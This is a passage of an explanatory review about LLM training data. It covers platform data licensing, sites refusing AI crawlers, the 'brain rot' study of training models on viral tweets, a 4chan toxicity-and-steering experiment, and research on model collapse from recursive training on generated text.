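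In DataComp-LM, votes may have mattered less than the choice of forum. The classifier compared well-rated explanations with random web pages, so it could learn how an explanation differs from a shop's product page. Because it didn't compare them with badly rated explanations, it had little chance to learn what voters liked. A developer could test this by training a second classifier on low-rated answers from the same forum. If both classifiers chose nearly the same pages, the votes would have contributed very little.

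Votes therefore seem worth using within a forum that has a clear purpose and enforces it, but much less worth using across a whole platform. Even a sensible vote is usually a quick reaction, so it is weak evidence of what the voter values on reflection.

### What platforms use and sell

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it listed public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with its AI assistant among the training data. In May 2025, it also began training on public posts by adults in the European Union, after offering users a form to object. Meta said it would not use private messages to friends and family.

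Terms that took effect in November 2024 explicitly allowed X to train AI models on users' posts. By then, X had introduced a setting that lets users keep their posts out of training for the chatbot Grok. In 2025, X merged with xAI, the company that makes Grok, and changed its rules to forbid outside developers from training large models on its posts.

Reddit sells access to its data, and before its stock market listing in 2024 it reported licensing contracts worth a total of $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Google and OpenAI both announced agreements with Reddit that year. Reddit also updated its robots.txt file in 2024 to disallow crawlers without an agreement. In 2025 it sued Anthropic, accusing the company of collecting Reddit users' posts without permission.

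Videos can enter a corpus as transcripts. The Pile included YouTube subtitles, and the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos. A transcript keeps the speaker's requests to like and subscribe, along with any spoken opening designed to stop people from scrolling away.

These disclosures show which companies have the posts or permission to use them, but not how many posts go into pretraining, how developers choose them, or whether likes and votes affect that choice. Reddit's data service supplies each post's score along with its text, so a licensee could easily keep only the popular posts or repeat them more often. A developer that used the whole archive would get a very different sample. Most posts attract little attention, so the sample would include a lot of text that people wrote hoping for engagement they never got.

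### Sites that refuse crawlers

In the summer and fall of 2023, OpenAI and Google announced ways to block AI training crawlers, and the number of websites blocking them rose quickly afterward. Longpre and colleagues examined 14,000 web domains and counted one as restricted if its robots.txt file fully blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI companies and web archives. Restricted domains supplied about 1 percent of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 percent by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and among news sites in that group, it rose from 3 percent to nearly 45 percent.

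Those figures overstate the loss to Common Crawl, because they count a site as restricted even if it refuses only OpenAI's crawlers. Among C4's largest domains, sites with 25.9 percent of the tokens refused OpenAI's crawlers, while sites with 13.3 percent refused Common Crawl's. Sites outside the news also refuse crawlers much less often. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 7.3 percent of 11,100 sites refused Common Crawl.

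Many websites also state restrictions in their terms of service, and Longpre and colleagues found that such restrictions covered about half of the tokens in the three corpora. Most crawlers ignore these terms because they can read robots.txt automatically but can't easily interpret a legal document. The terms may matter in court, but they have probably had little effect on what crawlers collect.

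Reputable and unreliable sources refuse AI crawlers at different rates. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organization that assesses news sources. They checked each site's robots.txt file and sent requests under the names of two AI crawlers to see whether the server would refuse them.

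| Form of refusal, 2025 | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt refuses at least one AI crawler | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| robots.txt refuses Common Crawl | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Server blocks "Anthropic-AI" | 18.0% | 10.2% |
| Server blocks "ClaudeBot" | 24.8% | 25.6% |

The gap in robots.txt files is large and has been growing. In September 2023, 23 percent of the reputable sites and 4.6 percent of the misinformation sites refused at least one AI crawler. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two groups still differed outside the 10,000 most visited sites. But the last row shows that misinformation sites blocked ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, as often as reputable ones did, even though they rarely mentioned it in robots.txt. The researchers didn't test whether servers blocked Common Crawl, so the difference in what it can collect from the two groups may be smaller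 than the robots.txt figures suggest.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found a similar pattern among 3,668 news outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4 percent disallowed OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 3.7 percent of those rated low. The share also varied with political leaning: 58.0 percent of neutral outlets disallowed the crawler, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. The study used the same organization's ratings, so it isn't an independent check on which outlets are reliable.

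Such refusals could raise the share of misinformation in training data. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found robots.txt files on 3,179 reputable sites and 493 misinformation sites. If every site supplied the same amount of text, misinformation sites would account for 13.4 percent of the total, or 22.5 percent after removing the sites that refuse Common Crawl. This calculation shows only the direction and rough scale of the effect, because real sites differ enormously in size and these lists don't reflect the balance of the web.

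Several things could weaken that effect in actual training data. A corpus built from old crawls still contains pages from sites that have since opted out, unless its developers apply later refusals to older pages, as Apertus's developers did. Filters may remove much of the misinformation. Large companies can also pay publishers for articles their crawlers can't collect, which few open projects can afford. Stoltz and colleagues cite an argument that barriers to training data will help large corporations far more than creative workers.

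Nobody has shown directly that refusals have changed what models learn. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine training sets. *Infini-News* (2026), which describes a searchable version of Common Crawl's separate news archive, offers slightly more direct evidence. It links a shift in the archive's article counts in late 2023 to the wave of refusals, but doesn't claim to have proved the cause. It also warns that later material may underrepresent publishers that block the crawler.

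It's also unclear whether refusals make a corpus more or less engagement-driven. Longpre and colleagues expected crawls to shift away from news, forums and social media and toward the websites of organizations and shops. That would remove many headlines written for feeds and increase the share of product pages written for search engines. A larger share of the remaining news would come from misinformation sites, many of which put engagement ahead of accuracy. The corpus could then contain less clickbait overall, but a larger share of it could be false.

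## What training on popular short posts does to a model

In the only direct test so far, training on only short viral tweets made four small language models worse at reasoning. The loss was large for one model and modest for the other three. The worst-affected model also declined after training on tweets nobody had liked, and even on ordinary web pages, so some of its loss had nothing to do with virality. Popular tweets harmed its reasoning more, but it isn't clear which of their properties was responsible.

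### The "brain rot" experiment

"Brain rot" is slang for the mental dulling that people blame on too much trivial online content. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, asked whether something similar happens to language models. They started with four models already trained as assistants: Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion weights, and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion.

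The researchers first continued pretraining each model on 1.22 million tokens of tweets, making three passes over the data. They then gave it instruction tuning, a form of post-training, on 5,000 example requests and answers. They gave the original models the same instruction tuning to make the comparison fair.

The tweets came from a collection of a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. The researchers defined junk in two ways:

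- **By engagement.** Junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes. Control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no reactions at all.
- **By content.** An OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled tweets as junk if they contained things like clickbait wording, exaggerated claims or boasts about a perfect life. Tweets it judged accurate, thoughtful or educational became the control. Its labels matched those of human judges 76 percent of the time.

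The engagement definition compares two extremes. Only about 3 percent of the tweets in the collection were popular enough to count as junk, and about 1 percent were long enough to count as control.

### What happened to the models

Llama 3 8B changed the most. These are its scores under the engagement definition, all on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Test | Original model | After control tweets | After junk tweets |
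|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, answered directly | 47.5 | 46.2 | 41.6 |
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts, average of 13 tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Finding the most common words in a long text | 91.8 | 83.7 | 52.3 |
| Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy score | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |

The science questions are the harder part of ARC, a set of grade-school exam questions. The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses what it would do in everyday situations.

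The gap between junk and control was much smaller for most of the other models:

| Model | Points lost on science questions, with reasoning | Points lost on long texts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.7 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.9 | 0.8 |

All eight differences are in the same direction, which is the best evidence that the effect isn't limited to one model. But the most quoted numbers, including 57.2 against 72.1, come from the most affected model. The alarming personality result depends even more on that model, since after training on nothing but junk, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 1.1 for psychopathy and Qwen3 4B only 2.1.

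### Skipped reasoning

Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers by type of error. Most often, the model had given an answer without any reasoning. Other times it had reasoned without a plan, or made a plan and left out some of the steps. The researchers call all three thought-skipping. In one analysis, the junk-trained model got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and thought-skipping accounted for 87 percent of those errors.

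This suggests that the model lost the habit of writing out its reasoning more than it lost knowledge. After junk training, it scored 4.6 points below the control when it had to answer directly and 14.9 points below when it could reason first. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model that no longer writes out its reasoning would lose most on the test where reasoning helps. The sorting covered only wrong answers, however, so it doesn't show how often the model skipped the reasoning and still got the answer right.

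Xing and colleagues tried to restore the model's habit of reasoning before it answers, without more training, by showing it a critique of its answer and asking it to try again. When the model wrote its own critiques, it skipped less reasoning but made more errors overall. With critiques from GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, thought-skipping fell to about its original level after six rounds, and many of the answers became correct. This doesn't prove that the model had kept its ability to reason, because the critiques also covered errors of fact and logic.

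### Popularity and length

The engagement definition combines brevity and popularity, so the researchers also tested each one separately on Llama 3 8B. One test compared short tweets with long ones, regardless of popularity, and the other compared tweets with more than 500 reactions to tweets with none, regardless of length.

| Harm from junk, compared with its control | Length only | Popularity only | Both |
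|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 10.0 | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Long texts | 16.9 | 13.7 | 18.7 |
| Rise in risk score on harmful requests | 28.6 | 6.4 | 20.8 |

The tweets' popularity harmed reasoning more than their length did, while their length did more harm to safety and somewhat more to the handling of long texts. A model trained on texts that all end within 30 tokens might well learn to keep its answers short, which would explain part of the length effect. The popularity effect is more surprising, since the training text didn't include the number of likes.

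By the paper's counts, popular tweets were on average about 10 percent longer than ignored ones, so the popularity effect can't be explained by popular tweets being shorter. Tweets with more than 500 reactions were of average length, making up 2.84 percent of the collection and 2.86 percent of its tokens. Tweets with no reactions were shorter, making up 42.68 percent of the collection but only 38.99 percent of its tokens.

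The model trained on tweets that were both short and popular also gave no reasoning in 75 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 30 percent for the model trained on short tweets.

None of this shows that engagement itself is the cause. Tweets with more than 500 reactions mostly come from accounts with a lot of followers, and those accounts may write about different things. In the control set of ignored tweets for the full engagement definition, 14 percent were exact copies of others and about 20 percent were near copies, which suggests that some were spam or automatic posts. The junk tweets were also angrier, more negative and more often about the writer. The researchers call these differences possible explanations and don't claim to have tested them.

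Clickbait wording may do less harm than one might expect. Tweets classed as junk for their content had about twice as many attention-seeking features (such as hashtags, capitalized words and clickbait phrases) as their controls. Yet training on them harmed reasoning and long-text skills less than training on tweets classed as junk for their engagement.

### Harm from other kinds of text

Further training on raw text can by itself make a model worse. Training on the control tweets raised Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 39.7, more than half of the rise that the junk tweets caused. Its risk score on harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 83.8 after training on tweets classed as good by content, and to 84.4 after training on tweets classed as junk by content, so the quality of the tweets made almost no difference on that test.

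The revised paper adds two comparisons. In one, the researchers trained Llama on the same amount of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In the other, they trained it on randomly chosen tweets.

| Training text | Science questions, with reasoning | Long texts | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
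| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, damaged reasoning as much as training on random tweets did. After training on short popular tweets, the model scored 9.4 points lower than after training on C4, and 14.9 points lower than after training on the control tweets, which were long and unpopular. The comparison with the control tweets therefore makes short popular tweets look worse than a comparison with more typical training text would. It's also odd that the control tweets did less damage than C4.

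For long texts, by contrast, C4 did little harm, but random tweets caused about three quarters as much loss as the junk. Most of the junk's damage therefore seems to come from training on tweets in general, probably because they are short, and choosing popular ones made it somewhat worse.

### Why the order of training matters

Xing and colleagues reversed the usual order by giving more pretraining to assistants that had already been through post-training. These assistants can lose more than a base model can, because raw text can undo some of what they learned in post-training.

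Before the final instruction tuning, the junk-trained Llama scored 30 on long texts and the control-trained one scored 81. Afterwards they scored 72 and 91, so the gap shrank from 51 points to 19. Much of the apparent damage was a failure to follow instructions, which 5,000 examples could partly repair. On the science questions, though, the gap grew from 5 points to 7 after instruction tuning.

The amount of text was also very small. A typical pretraining corpus is at least 160,000 times as large. So few tweets seem unlikely to have erased much of a model's knowledge, and more likely to have changed how it responds to questions.

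The size of each adjustment to the model's weights also mattered a lot. With adjustments ten times as large as in the main experiment, the long-text score fell to 12 after junk and to 40 after control tweets. With adjustments a tenth as large, the scores were 88 and 92. Junk was worse in every case, but a developer who makes smaller adjustments would see a much smaller loss, though the model would also learn less from the new text.

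### Smaller doses of junk

No developer would train a general assistant only on viral tweets, so the mixtures may be more informative than the headline result. These are Llama's scores as the share of junk rises:

| Junk share | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junk by engagement: science, with reasoning | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Junk by engagement: long texts | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
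| Junk by content: science, with reasoning | 76.6 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 67.7 |
| Junk by content: long texts | 93.8 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 86.2 |

Under the engagement definition, raising the share of junk from 0 to 20 percent lowered the model's score on the science questions by less than a point, while raising it from 80 to 100 percent lowered the score by about 7 points. Under the content definition, replacing a fifth of the junk with good tweets fully restored the reasoning score.

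For comparison, Xing and colleagues estimate that social media and similar user-written text makes up about 17 percent of the Pile, EleutherAI's open corpus. Viral posts would be a small part of that. The results from the mixtures suggest that so small a share would do little measurable harm, at least on these tests. The researchers say their experiment doesn't imitate pretraining from scratch. It's closer to a company updating an existing model with a large batch of fresh social media posts, as a platform with its own AI model might do.

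### Attempts at repair

To test whether further training could undo the damage, the researchers tuned the junk-trained Llama on up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk. In separate runs, they trained it on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages from C4 before instruction tuning. The extra instruction examples helped more than the web pages, but neither restored the original scores.

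| Test | Gap to the original model before repair | Gap after the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

Xing and colleagues conclude that the model had "deeply internalized" the effect. The long-text result doesn't fit that conclusion well, since more than half of the gap closed. The reasoning gap barely moved, but the instruction examples came from Alpaca, a general collection not designed to teach step-by-step reasoning. If the model had lost the habit of reasoning before it answers, the obvious remedy would be examples that demonstrate the habit, but the researchers deliberately avoided data suited to their tests. The original Llama had also received far more post-training than the repair provided. The experiment therefore shows that a light, general repair isn't enough,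 but leaves open whether the damage is permanent.

### The revised paper

The first version of the paper appeared in October 2025. Its project page, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, describes the results as evidence that "data quality is a causal driver of LLM capability decay." The October 2026 revision calls the work a pilot study in its title. It now concludes that the social effects of data "could be a causal driver" of decline in continual pretraining, and limits its findings to Twitter and the models tested. In university publicity that same month, Texas A&M Stories' *AI models can get brain rot, too* (2026) still announced that researchers "have determined" that models get brain rot like humans do.

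Because the researchers assigned the training text, the experiment can support the narrow causal claim that one set of tweets harmed this model more than the other did. It is uncertain whether engagement caused the difference.

The revision also changed Llama's scores after training on control tweets and mixtures, but not its scores after all-junk training. The control score for reasoning fell only from 74.9 to 72.1, but on one long-text task the score for an even mix of junk and control fell from 94.1 to 59.4. The revision gives the original model's score on the directly answered science questions as 47.5 in one table and 53.2 in another. The tables show one score per condition, without a margin of error, so differences of a few points could be chance, though gaps of 15 points or more are harder to attribute to chance.

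No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. The revision includes one test on a larger model, Llama 3 70B. Its score on the science questions it answered directly fell from 57.8 to 52.7 after all-junk training, about as much as the small model's. But that test had no control group, so further training on any raw text could have caused the drop.

### When toxic text makes a model easier to correct

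Bad text in pretraining can even be useful if the developer plans to correct the model later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They then trained others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The 4chan posts made up 5 to 25 percent of the total, and the amount of C4 text stayed the same.

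As one would expect, 4chan made the raw models more toxic. The order reversed once the researchers tried to correct them. These are toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the study's two tests:

| Correction | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
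| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering means changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. The researchers first find a direction in those numbers that separates toxic text from harmless text. While the model writes, they shift its activations along that direction, away from the toxic side.

This works badly if the direction for toxicity is close to the direction for something else. Suppose the cosine similarity between "toxic" and "about politics" is 0.8. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also pushes them 0.8 units away from politics, and the model becomes worse at discussing elections. At a similarity of 0.3, the side effect is less than half as large. Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. In a toy model, they found that a feature became less entangled as the training data included more examples of it.

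The larger models' results were consistent with that explanation. A simple classifier identified toxic text more accurately from the activations of the model trained on 4chan. Steering also harmed that model's predictions less. The model without 4chan needed medium steering to lower its toxicity to 28, which raised its average prediction penalty from 2.60 to 2.72. The model with 10 percent 4chan reached a toxicity of 16 with a penalty of 2.65.

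With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 percent 4chan data and rose again beyond that. Li and colleagues also report that attacks meant to draw out harmful answers succeeded slightly less often against the steered model with 4chan data, at 38.5 percent compared with 46 percent without it. They used only 200 prompts, so that difference could easily be chance.

Li and colleagues call their result a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter out toxic text. That's too much to conclude from models with a billion weights and text from one forum. The result does undermine the assumption that bad qualities in the corpus will carry over to the assistant.

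The 4chan study doesn't contradict the brain rot study, because they measured different things. Developers can name, detect and counter a trait like toxicity, but skipped reasoning is a missing skill, and restoring a skill may be harder than suppressing a trait. The 4chan study also covers abusive text rather than popular text, since 4chan posts can't be liked.

### Junk in pretraining from scratch

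*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) tested cruder junk on models trained from scratch. The researchers started with 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and added either random words or real documents with their words shuffled, using up to eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text. Larger models performed surprisingly well despite the random words, and with enough training they benefited from the shuffled documents, probably because these still showed which words are common.

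A model that sees both kinds of text can learn to treat them as separate, which fits the finding that small doses of viral tweets did little harm. But viral tweets are fluent English with a point of view, so they are harder to tell apart from normal writing than shuffled words are, and they contain attitudes a model could pick up. Nobody seems to have trained a model from scratch with and without viral posts, so the effect of engagement-optimized text on ordinary pretraining can still only be inferred.

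### Whether clickbait style carries over

Xing and colleagues measured test scores but did not check whether the models' own writing came to resemble clickbait. A model trained on viral tweets could get science questions wrong and still write emails that don't read like clickbait.

The 4chan experiment is the closest thing to a test of style. The raw model's score on the second toxicity test rose from 31 to 46 when 4chan made up 10 percent of the corpus. Clickbait headlines would very likely affect a raw model in the same way. Whether they would affect a finished assistant is much less certain, since the same experiment shows that later correction can more than cancel the effect. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), post-training removed most of pretraining text's influence on a model's personality scores.

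Text other than viral posts can also change a model's manner. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) found that continual pretraining on different kinds of writing shifted both personality scores and reasoning. It links better reasoning in one model to training text with few social niceties. If that is right, chatty text might weaken reasoning whether or not it was popular.

Researchers could test clickbait's effect on a model's style directly and at little expense. They could train two models on corpora that differ only in how much clickbait they contain, give both the same post-training, and ask each for a thousand ordinary pieces of writing, such as a headline for a story about bus timetables or a summary of a lease. Readers who didn't know which model was which could then count the teasers, exaggerations and appeals for a reaction.

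### How to isolate engagement

To find out whether engagement itself affects a model, researchers would need popular and unpopular texts that are otherwise alike. The Upworthy archive contains some, because the winning and losing headlines in each test share a story, a publisher and a format. One model could train on the winners and another on losers of the same length. The 12,448 usable headline tests would supply roughly 250,000 tokens of winners, about a fifth of what Xing and colleagues used. However, Upworthy's losing headlines are clickbait too, so finding no difference wouldn't prove much.

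Researchers could run a larger version of this experiment with tweets. For each popular tweet, they could look for an ignored one of the same length, by the same account, from the same month and on the same topic, excluding spam and copies. They could then mix each set into ordinary web text at 1, 5 and 20 percent, train several copies of a model that isn't yet an assistant, and give them all full post-training. Repeating the comparison with longer posts would show whether popularity does more harm when the text is short.

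If popular tweets still weakened a model's reasoning when the accounts were matched, the cause would be something about their wording, and filtering text by popularity might be worthwhile. If the difference disappeared, a popularity filter would mostly remove tweets by famous people.

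## Model collapse from repeated training on model output

In the basic form of model collapse, each model trains only on the previous model's output, so rare kinds of text disappear and the rest becomes less varied. This happens even if nobody clicks on, likes or selects any of the text. Keeping the old text in the training data slows the collapse greatly, and adding new human writing can prevent the worst of it. No published study appears to have documented collapse in a model that people use, although the usual tests could easily miss a gradual loss of rare text.

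### How a rare topic disappears

Suppose 1 percent of the posts on a town's forum are about the night bus. A very simple model trains on a random sample of 100 posts, then generates new ones on the same topics in the same proportions. Each post in the sample has a 99 percent chance of being about something else, so the chance that none of them is about the night bus is 0.99^100, about 37 percent. If that happens, the model never generates a post about the night bus, and if each later model trains only on the previous model's posts, the topic never returns.

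If the topic survives the first round, it can still disappear later. The chance that it has vanished is about 53 percent after two generations and more than 80 percent after ten. Sometimes a sample contains two or three night-bus posts, and the topic becomes more common for a while. Eventually only one topic remains, and the night bus has a 1 percent chance of being that topic.

Larger samples make this much slower. A sample of 1,000 posts would leave out the night bus only about 4 times in 100,000. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that how long a word lasts is roughly proportional to how often it appeared in the original corpus. A word that appeared 10,000 times should therefore last about a thousand times as long as one that appeared ten times.

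### How variety shrinks

The same thing happens to quantities that vary along a scale. Suppose the lengths of the forum's posts follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A model measures the mean length of 100 posts and the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean and shows how widely the lengths vary. It then uses those two numbers to generate 100 new lengths, which the next model measures.

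Fitting the model uses the sample's mean in place of the true mean, which is unknown. The sample's mean is always at the center of the sample, so distances from it are a little too short, and the measured variance is on average 99 percent of the real one. After 100 generations, the expected variance is 0.99^100 of the original, again about 37 percent.

The standard statistical correction is to divide by 99 instead of 100 when averaging the squared distances. This keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. If many people ran the experiment, a few would end up with an enormous variance, which would keep the average constant while nearly everyone else's variance shrank toward zero. After 100 generations, the median variance would be about 36 percent of the original with the correction and 13 percent without it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025)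 argues for this reason that researchers should judge collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models. A developer trains only one sequence and can't benefit from an average over thousands.

### The *Nature* experiment

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, made model collapse widely known. The researchers took OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, and trained it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation on those continuations, and the paper includes examples of output up to the ninth generation.

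The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Training on the real articles had lowered it from 115 to 34. They then tried two versions of the loop:

- **No original text kept.** The later models trained only on generated text. They still learned some of the task, but the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points."
- **A tenth of the original text kept.** Each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the real articles. Performance declined only slightly.

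In one case, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors when given a passage about medieval church towers. Overall, later models lost unusual text and wrote more of what the first model would have rated as probable. They also added errors of their own, including some text the first model would almost never have produced.

Shumailov and colleagues identify three causes of model collapse. One is sampling error, the cause in the night-bus example. A model can also be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate clusters. Finally, the training procedure can introduce errors even with unlimited data.

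The experiment's design probably affected how fast the models declined. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and is likely to remove rare wording faster than random sampling would. But every generation continued real Wikipedia passages, which must have kept the models closer to the original text. The paper's abstract warns of "irreversible defects" from indiscriminate training on model output, though the damage was much milder when a tenth of the real text was kept in the training data.

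### What changes when old text is kept

In most early experiments, including the first version of this one, each new batch of text replaced the last. On the web, however, old pages usually stay up when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied to the early studies in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (April 2024), before the *Nature* version came out. They compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on all the text produced so far.

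They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers then trained the next model from scratch. When the new collection replaced the earlier text, the models' errors on the original kind of story increased from one generation to the next. When it was added to the earlier text, errors stayed level or fell. The larger amount of text explains only part of this difference. When the researchers enlarged the purely model-written collection to the same size, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

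The bell curve shows why accumulation works. By the tenth generation, the newest batch is only a tenth of the pool, so its random error moves the pool's mean a tenth as far. The loss of variance depends on the square of that movement, which makes it a hundredth as large. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derived the exact formula. With *n* samples per generation, the expected share of the variance that remains is:

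(1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/4n) × (1 − 1/9n) × (1 − 1/16n) × …

With replacement, every factor is 1 − 1/n. For 100 samples per generation and no correction to the variance, this gives:

| Generations | Variance left, replacement | Variance left, accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 98.4% |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a similar result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. After 100 generations, the error is 100 times its starting value if new data replaces the old, but only 1.6 times if the data accumulates, in which case it never exceeds 1.64 times. If developers discard the real data but generate a larger collection each time, the error after 100 generations is about 5 times its starting value and keeps growing slowly.

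In their experiment on pictures of faces, the models' errors rose slowly despite accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. TinyStories is also an odd dataset for a study of human and synthetic text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories.

Because no developer can train on an ever-growing pool forever, Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which all text stays available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. These models did worse than with full accumulation but better than with replacement. The 2024 preprint says the losses appeared to level off, while the published version (2025) describes "slow and gradual" degradation.

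### When more data stop helping

Even if errors stay bounded, model-written text could make further data collection less useful. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of training on a mixture of good data and data from a source that is slightly wrong. In a simple case, the model's error is approximately:

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the amount of noise in the data, *d* is the number of quantities the model has to learn, and *n* is the number of examples. *p* is the synthetic share of the data, and c² is the error that would remain if the model trained on unlimited synthetic data alone. More examples shrink only the first term.

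Suppose σ² and c² are both 1, and *d* is 100. With 10,000 examples, 10 percent of them synthetic, the error is 0.01 + 0.01, or 0.02. Collecting a hundred times as many examples lowers it only to 0.0101. With good data alone, the error would have fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Dohmatob and colleagues report that synthetic data can have this effect even when it makes up one example in a thousand. They are correct that any fixed share of synthetic data limits improvement, but the effect can be too small to notice. At one in a thousand, the second term in this example is one millionth, and a developer would need about 100 million examples before it was as large as the first.

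This formula also applies to faulty data written by people. For example, clickbait would have the same effect if it differed from the ordinary prose the developer wanted to model.

### Eight meanings of "collapse"

These results seem to contradict one another partly because researchers use the word "collapse" for different things. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. They also forecast which kinds of collapse are likely if developers keep adding new text to old:

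| What gets worse | Definitions in use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on real data | Any increase; a catastrophic increase; an increase without limit | No catastrophic or unlimited increase |
| The range of what models produce | Variety falls to zero; whole categories vanish or merge; rare cases vanish; models invent things outside the real data | Some rare cases and categories will be lost, but how many is unclear |
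| The value of more data | Errors stop falling at the usual rate as data increase | May change |

In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this model collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered the same graph evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined how long total collapse would take. In the night-bus example, the expected number of generations before only one topic remains grows in proportion to the number of posts in each sample. They estimate that with as much text as the public web contains, people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This estimate accounts only for sampling error, and rare topics would disappear much earlier.

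Schaeffer and Kazdan also worked on the accumulation studies, so the position paper isn't an independent assessment of them. Its forecast also depends on what its writers consider realistic. But the paper's distinction between errors that grow without limit and a gradual loss of rare cases is useful, because evidence against the first is often taken as evidence against the second.

### What the 2026 studies add

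*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) gives the most precise answer so far to how much human data a loop needs. Turgeman and Tirer returned to the bell curve but added new real data in every round. The model trains on everything in the pool, with no labels to show which data are real. They proved that its estimates eventually become correct if any fixed share of each new batch is real, even 1 percent.

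The share of real data in each new batch can even shrink toward zero, if it does so slowly enough. The test is to multiply that share by the batch's share of the whole pool, then add up the results over all rounds. If the sum grows without limit, the estimates become correct; otherwise, some error always remains.

"Eventually" can be a very long time, however. Turgeman and Tirer also worked out how much more data the model needs to halve its squared error:

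| Synthetic share of each new batch | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 2 times as much |
| 75% | 4 times as much |
| 90% | 32 times as much |
| 99% | About 10^15 times as much |

When less than half of the training data is synthetic, the synthetic data makes the estimates worse but doesn't change how fast they improve. Above half, improvement slows, and at 99 percent it practically stops. An experiment with an image generator mostly matched the theory. At every synthetic share below 100 percent, the pictures became better than the first model's, although at high shares they stopped improving after a while.

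Whether a 90 percent share counts as collapse depends on the definition. The estimates eventually become correct, but *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and the 90 percent case meets that definition. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that prevention takes more human data than earlier work had implied. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that even accumulation avoids collapse only under certain technical conditions.

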